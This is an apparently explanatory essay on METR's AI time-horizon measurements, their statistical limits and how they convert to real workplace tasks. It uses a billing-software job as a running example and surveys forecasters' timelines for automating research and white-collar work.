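The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, because many people could solve them in parallel. Six months of billing work is therefore not a single task of about 1,000 hours. Most complaints are separate short tasks, and the long tasks are those that depend on earlier work, such as tracing a month-end difference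 through three changes to the discount rules.

### The November 2026 update

During 2026, the best agents became too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median forecast, made in January, of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in a progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

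On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, so that length had reached Cotra's 80th percentile before the end of the year.

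Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, since few companies would pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same test. In that respect, the new numbers are less solid than the old ones.

The update also covers work that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is some progress, since Claude Opus 5.5's designs were "borderline above the bar", while every model's had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

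These tasks resemble the part of the billing job marked "unknown" in the table of competences, where someone has to decide whether a small unexplained difference matters. The manager can't infer much about that decision from a 40-hour horizon on automatically scored tasks, even if an accountant would need only ten minutes to make it.

### How much the curve can tell a forecaster

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting the data for 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a curve that could bend. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

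Outside that range the old assumption held up fairly well, and the paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. It warns that the curve could be flat or steep again for longer tasks. If tasks of 40 to 150 hours are about equally hard for agents, one new model might master nearly all of them at once, whereas the same amount of technical progress would move the horizon much less if difficulty rises steeply with length.

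Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

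A 50% success rate can also describe two different kinds of agent: one that has an even chance every time it closes the books, and one that always succeeds at half of companies and always fails at the rest. The first would get six month-ends in a row right only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). The second would have a 50% chance of getting all six right at a given company, and the manager could tell from the first attempt or two whether it succeeds at theirs.

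Actual results fall between these cases, but nearer the second. In an example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, while independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Trial runs on the company's own past month-ends are therefore more informative than a published average.

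The curve also can't show how the risk of failure changes while an agent works, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues. An agent that loses details at every compaction should become more likely to fail as a job goes on, while one that is getting to know the code should become less likely to fail. Both could produce the same curve, because a ten-hour task differs from a one-hour task in many ways besides its length. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two, if researchers allow for runs that fail together for an unrelated reason, such as a fault in the test system.

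### Contractors and insiders

METR's human times come from people with little or no prior context, so an 8-hour horizon should be compared to a day's work by a low-context worker, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time, and METR advises against reading the horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced time horizons, includes a small experiment that timed an internal code repository's maintainers and outside contractors on five of its recent issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

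If the same range holds for the billing software, a job that takes one of its engineers 8 hours would take a contractor 40 to 144 hours. The contractor's time is the one to compare with METR's horizon. With a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the wait until the agent has an even chance is

3.6 × log₂(contractor hours/40) months.

| Contractor's time as a multiple of the engineer's | Contractor hours | Doublings needed | Wait |
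|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 80 | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 18 | 144 | 1.85 | 6.7 months |

The wait is short even in the worst row, because the horizon grows exponentially and a large increase takes only a few doublings. The wait is longer if the company wants 80% success. On the illustrative curve above, the agent's 80% horizon is 10 hours, so it needs two to four more doublings, or about 7 to 14 months. The wait also depends on the current 50% horizon, which is uncertain. If it is 17 hours instead of 40, the wait in the last row rises from 7 months to 11, and if it is 92 hours, the wait falls to a little over 2 months.

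### Why the conversion may be wrong

Five issues from one repository are weak evidence for any forecast, and the multiple probably depends on the length of the job. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to learn the billing code before any task and then works as fast as the engineers. A ten-minute fix takes the contractor 130 minutes, or 13 times as long, but an eight-hour job takes ten hours, or only 1.25 times as long. In that case, the agent's current horizon is already long enough. However, bigger jobs usually involve more of the system, so reading time may grow too.

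Agents also lose less time to unfamiliar code than contractors do, because they can read in minutes what may take a contractor a day. The agents in METR's tests begin each task without notes from earlier work, but the billing agent in its fourth month has many. For questions that those notes answer, it has some of the knowledge an insider would have.

Long tasks also include some learning on the job. By the third week of a 144-hour task, the contractor knows the code well, and some of the measured time went into learning it. An agent that completes the same task must have made up for that learning with its context and notes or with what it knew beforehand. As METR's tasks get longer, they should therefore provide better evidence of whether agents can manage without updating their weights.

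But the tasks are self-contained, so the agent can find whatever it needs in the files. In the billing job, only someone in finance knows some of the missing context. However long its horizon, the agent would have to ask, and the person may not be able to put the answer into words. If a competence doesn't improve with the horizon at all, the formula is wrong to predict a delay of some months, because the real delay depends on a different invention or on a colleague writing something down.

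### Results on real work

Several groups have checked agents' work against the standards of people who know the project. The oldest of these studies, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four did not include adequate tests, and three also had formatting or documentation problems. Fixing those four would have taken about 26 minutes each, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

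Missing context doesn't explain these failures well. METR chose projects whose discussions are public and whose code is well documented, and judged that the tasks required no private knowledge. The agent didn't follow the house style, though it could have looked it up. Better instructions or a newer model could fix that without learning on the job.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked maintainers to review AI-written changes without telling them where the changes came from. According to daily.dev, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes and would have accepted about half of those that passed the automatic tests. The study also found weaker evidence that quality, as maintainers judge it, improves more slowly than test scores.

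Current models still have trouble meeting the standards of a particular workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which six models attempted tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

OpenAI has published figures on a much larger scale. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work. The 40-hour horizon on METR's suite is about 13 times as long, which is within the range of 5 to 18 from the contractor experiment. This match could be a coincidence, since real tasks are also vaguer and harder to check than METR's.

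The doubling of the success rate in seven months is more informative. If agents needed to update their weights on the job before they could do such work, new releases should have helped much less. But OpenAI may have trained its newer models partly on its own staff's work, which would make the improvement a case of frequent retraining.

The gap looks much wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend, and finds the estimates 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Faisal gives the companies' own 80% horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

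Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. For example, a request might depend on a file that no longer exists. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the agent would have to complete 94% of the others (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall, and on the illustrative curve this alone cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter. An insider's advantage of 8 to 1 would then widen the gap to 32-fold, close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. These numbers are invented, so they only show that such a gap can arise even if METR measures its own tasks correctly.

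For the billing job, Naam's comparison is still the better guide to how much checking the agent needs. A manager who sees a long horizon on a chart and expects the agent to finish four out of five day-long jobs will probably be disappointed. The comparison is less useful for forecasting because it covers two companies over a few months.

### What forecasters expect

The best-known argument that the lack of on-the-job learning will hold agents back comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June 2025, Patel (2025) called this lack "a huge huge problem" after spending about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast. The models were about five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, and they did not improve. Patel's human editors had become very good by noticing many small things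 for themselves.

Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each one plays, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has to play well after reading notes on what went wrong. If AI progress stopped completely, Patel expects that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that can't build up context can't work as real employees. He gives even odds that AI will do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

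Playing the saxophone is a good example of a skill that notes can't teach, but few duties in the billing job are like it. Patel also gives the example of a coding agent, which is closer to that job. The agent would undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary made at compaction left out the reason for it. A comment in the code would have prevented that. The editors are the hardest case to answer because they learned from slow, vague feedback and nobody wrote their lessons down.

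On November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel announced a much shorter timeline, in which he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

Mathematics is weak evidence about learning on the job, because the agents that finished enormous proofs in 11 and 24 days had a proof checker to correct them. But the change of mind makes sense if AI can soon do AI research, because the missing kind of learning is a research problem that automated researchers might solve years earlier than people would.

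In reply to the original argument, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that other weaknesses hold agents back first, and that ordinary fine-tuning may be enough to teach them what they need. METR's 2025 review supports the first point, since the agent there failed to use information it already had. The second point is less certain. Fine-tuning works well for frequent tasks of a familiar kind, but the experiments on writing experience into weights mostly used small models and short tests.

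In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that AI could replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029.

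The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

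Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from several trends, including AI's skill at choosing research directions, the productivity gains that staff report and the share of research tasks that AI handles. None of these trends measures learning on the job separately. That may matter little for the forecast about AI researchers, because a laboratory owns its models' weights and the records of its own research, so it can retrain its agents whenever it likes. The billing company can't do this with a rented model. The gap matters more for the forecast about all white-collar work, which covers thousands of companies with unusual contracts and unwritten customs. That forecast can come true by 2028 only if notes and shared retraining are enough for such work, or if someone solves on-the-job learning by then.

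The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate on November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Like the AI Futures numbers, these estimates cover every obstacle at once, so the manager can't tell from the disagreement how much depends on memory.

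### Three scenarios for the billing job

The company needs to know which kind of learning is holding back its own agent, because each possibility leads to a different forecast, but it doesn't need to settle the general debate.

| Scenario | Observation that would favour it | Forecast for an engineer's 8-hour billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Notes suffice | With its notes, the agent keeps improving on new problems until it matches an experienced engineer | 80% success now, 95% in about 7 months |
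| Frequent retraining suffices | Progress with notes stalls, then resumes after each new model or occasional adapter | 80% success in about 7 to 14 months |
| Per-agent weight learning is needed | New models don't help with this company's problems, but continual training on the agent's own recent work does | The horizon trend gives no date |

All the dates assume a 40-hour horizon, a doubling every 3.6 months and the illustrative curve. They also assume that the horizon applies to billing work. The results from OpenAI and Google make that doubtful, so the manager should treat the dates as the early end of the range.

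If notes are enough, the agent has an insider's knowledge, and the task counts as an 8-hour one. The agent's 80% horizon is 10 hours, which is already long enough. For 95% success, its 95% horizon has to grow from 2.2 hours to 8, which takes just under two doublings. The company can start now, with an engineer checking the work, and reduce the checking as new models arrive.

If frequent retraining suffices, notes alone never make the agent an insider. It has to be able to do the job as a contractor would, so the full 40 to 144 hours apply. New models bring it closer to that level, and an occasional adapter trained on the company's records may shorten the wait. The company should avoid building a harness that works with only one model and repeat its tests whenever a new model comes out.

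In the third scenario, the agent could have a time horizon of a thousand hours on METR's tasks and still misjudge the same month-end differences in its sixth month as in its first. The relevant forecast is then when companies will be able to buy agents that safely learn from their own work. One estimate, which Patel made before the change of mind, gives even odds for 2032. Until such agents are available, people have to keep those duties, however fast the horizon grows.

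Different scenarios can also hold for different parts of the same job. Suppose the billing software takes 160 hours of an engineer's time each month: 130 for complaints, routine fixes and checklists, 24 for tracing problems through the whole system, and 6 for judgments about unexplained differences. If notes are enough for the routine work, retraining is enough for the tracing, and neither is enough for the judgments, the agent can take on about 81% of the hours now and 96% within 7 to 14 months. If the tracing also turns out to need per-agent learning, the share stays at 81%, and the company still needs an engineer for 30 hours a month.
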